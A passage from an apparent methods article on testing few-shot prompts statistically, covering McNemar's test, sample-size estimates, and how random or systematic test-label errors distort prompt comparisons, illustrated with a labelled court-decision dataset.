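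With eight examples and 10% noise, 0.9⁸ = 43% of draws will contain no wrong labels. The given and corrected prompts are then identical and need only one run, but these draws still count towards the average. Grouping the other draws by the number of wrong labels shows whether the loss grows with the errors, as it should if they are the cause.

The comparison between two prompts should use a paired test such as McNemar's. It depends only on b, the number of queries that only the first prompt gets right, and c, the number that only the second gets right:

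statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the zero-shot prompt and the prompt with the labels as given divide the 500 queries like this.

| | Few-shot right | Few-shot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot right | 400 | 40 |
| Zero-shot wrong | 20 | 40 |

The statistic is 20² / 60 = 6.7, which gives p = 0.01. An unpaired comparison of 88% and 84% gives p = 0.07 on the same data. When b + c is below about 25, an exact binomial test is safer.

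McNemar's test applies to one draw at a time. Pooling ten draws in one test would count every query ten times and make the result look far more certain than it is. A better method is to average each query's result over the draws, then resample both queries and draws to get a confidence interval.

The number of queries needed depends on the difference in accuracy d and on the share s of queries that exactly one of the prompts gets right. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, it is approximately

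n = [1.96 × √s + 0.84 × √(s − d²)]² / d²

In the example, s is 60/500 = 12% and d is 4 points, so n is about 590. The 500 queries were slightly too few for a test planned in advance, although the result was significant.

| Difference to detect | s = 6% | s = 12% | s = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,175 | 2,350 | 3,920 |
| 4 points | 290 | 590 | 980 |
| 8 points | not possible | 145 | 245 |

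The AG News study, *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, reaches a similar figure, estimating that detecting a 4-point gain would take at least 700 articles rather than the 200 it used. Capable models usually gain little from correct examples, so on familiar tasks the difference of interest may be nearer 2 points, and detecting that takes thousands of queries. A 200-query test that finds "no significant difference" is therefore very weak evidence that the labels don't matter.

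A pilot of 100 queries gives a rough value of s. It is usually smaller when comparing given labels with corrected labels than when comparing either with zero-shot, because the given-label and corrected-label prompts differ in only a few words. The noise loss is therefore often easier to measure than the clean gain.

### Errors in the test labels

The test queries usually come from the same source as the examples, so some of their labels are probably wrong too. Random errors in the test labels make the differences between prompts look smaller. Suppose a share e of the test labels are wrong, independently of the model's answers and spread evenly over the other classes. A model with true accuracy a then gets

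measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a) × e/(m − 1)

where m is the number of classes. The first term covers right answers with correct test labels. The second covers wrong answers that happen to match a wrong test label. Subtracting the formula for one prompt from that for another gives

measured difference = true difference × (1 − e × m/(m − 1))

With four classes and 10% wrong test labels, the measured difference in accuracy between two prompts is 0.87 times the true difference. True accuracies of 95% and 91% become 85.7% and 82.2%, so a 4-point difference shrinks to 3.5. The order of the prompts stays the same, but a test that needed 590 queries with correct labels needs about 730. With two classes, the factor is 0.80.

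Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can reverse the ranking of the two prompts. If annotators put a certain kind of query in the wrong class in both the example pool and the test set, a model that copies this mistake from its examples is marked right, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 40 of 500 test queries are of this kind, and both prompts get 414 of the other 460 right. On the 40 affected queries, the zero-shot prompt gives the true class 36 times and the annotators' class twice, while the few-shot prompt gives the true class 10 times and the annotators' class 30 times. The few-shot prompt then scores 444 to the zero-shot prompt's 416 by the annotators' labels, although by the true classes it loses 424 to 450.

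| Prompt | Accuracy by the given test labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 83.2% | 90.0% |
| Few-shot | 88.8% | 84.8% |

The few-shot prompt scores 5.6 points higher than the zero-shot prompt on the given test labels but 5.2 points lower on the correct ones. Correcting its examples would lower its score on the given labels, so someone who ran the four-prompt test without correcting the test labels would conclude that the wrong labels in the examples were helping.

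On the Ukrainian court decisions, models scored 10 to 17 points lower with the original test labels than with the revised ones. Ovcharov first labelled 300 decisions with text-matching rules, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label them too. The two sets of labels agreed on 205 decisions. Nemotron Super 3 broke the tie on the other 95, which settled 68 and left 27 that Ovcharov discarded. The paper puts the error rate at about 9%, which matches the 27 discarded decisions. But errors in 27 of 300 decisions could lower a score by at most 9 points, so the rules probably mislabelled some of the 68 as well.

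Nemotron Super 3 was also one of the models tested. On the 205 decisions where it had no vote, it tied with Llama 4 Maverick at 98.0%. On the 68 where its vote decided the label, it scored 89.7%, while Maverick's overall score implies that Maverick scored about 71% on them. Ovcharov acknowledges that Nemotron's score there may be inflated. A few-shot prompt has the same advantage when one model labelled both its examples and the test set.

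To compare two prompts, only the test queries they answer differently need their labels checked by hand. When both prompts give the same answer to a query, they are both right or both wrong whatever its true label is, so the query can't affect the difference between their scores. In the McNemar example, the queries to check are the 60 that only one prompt gets right, plus any of the 40 that both get wrong in different ways, so at most 100 of the 500. The people checking them shouldn't know which prompt gave which answer.

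Before testing whether wrong labels are to blame, someone who knows what the labels are for has to decide whose definition of a class counts, since an unusual label can be a company's own convention or an annotator's mistake.
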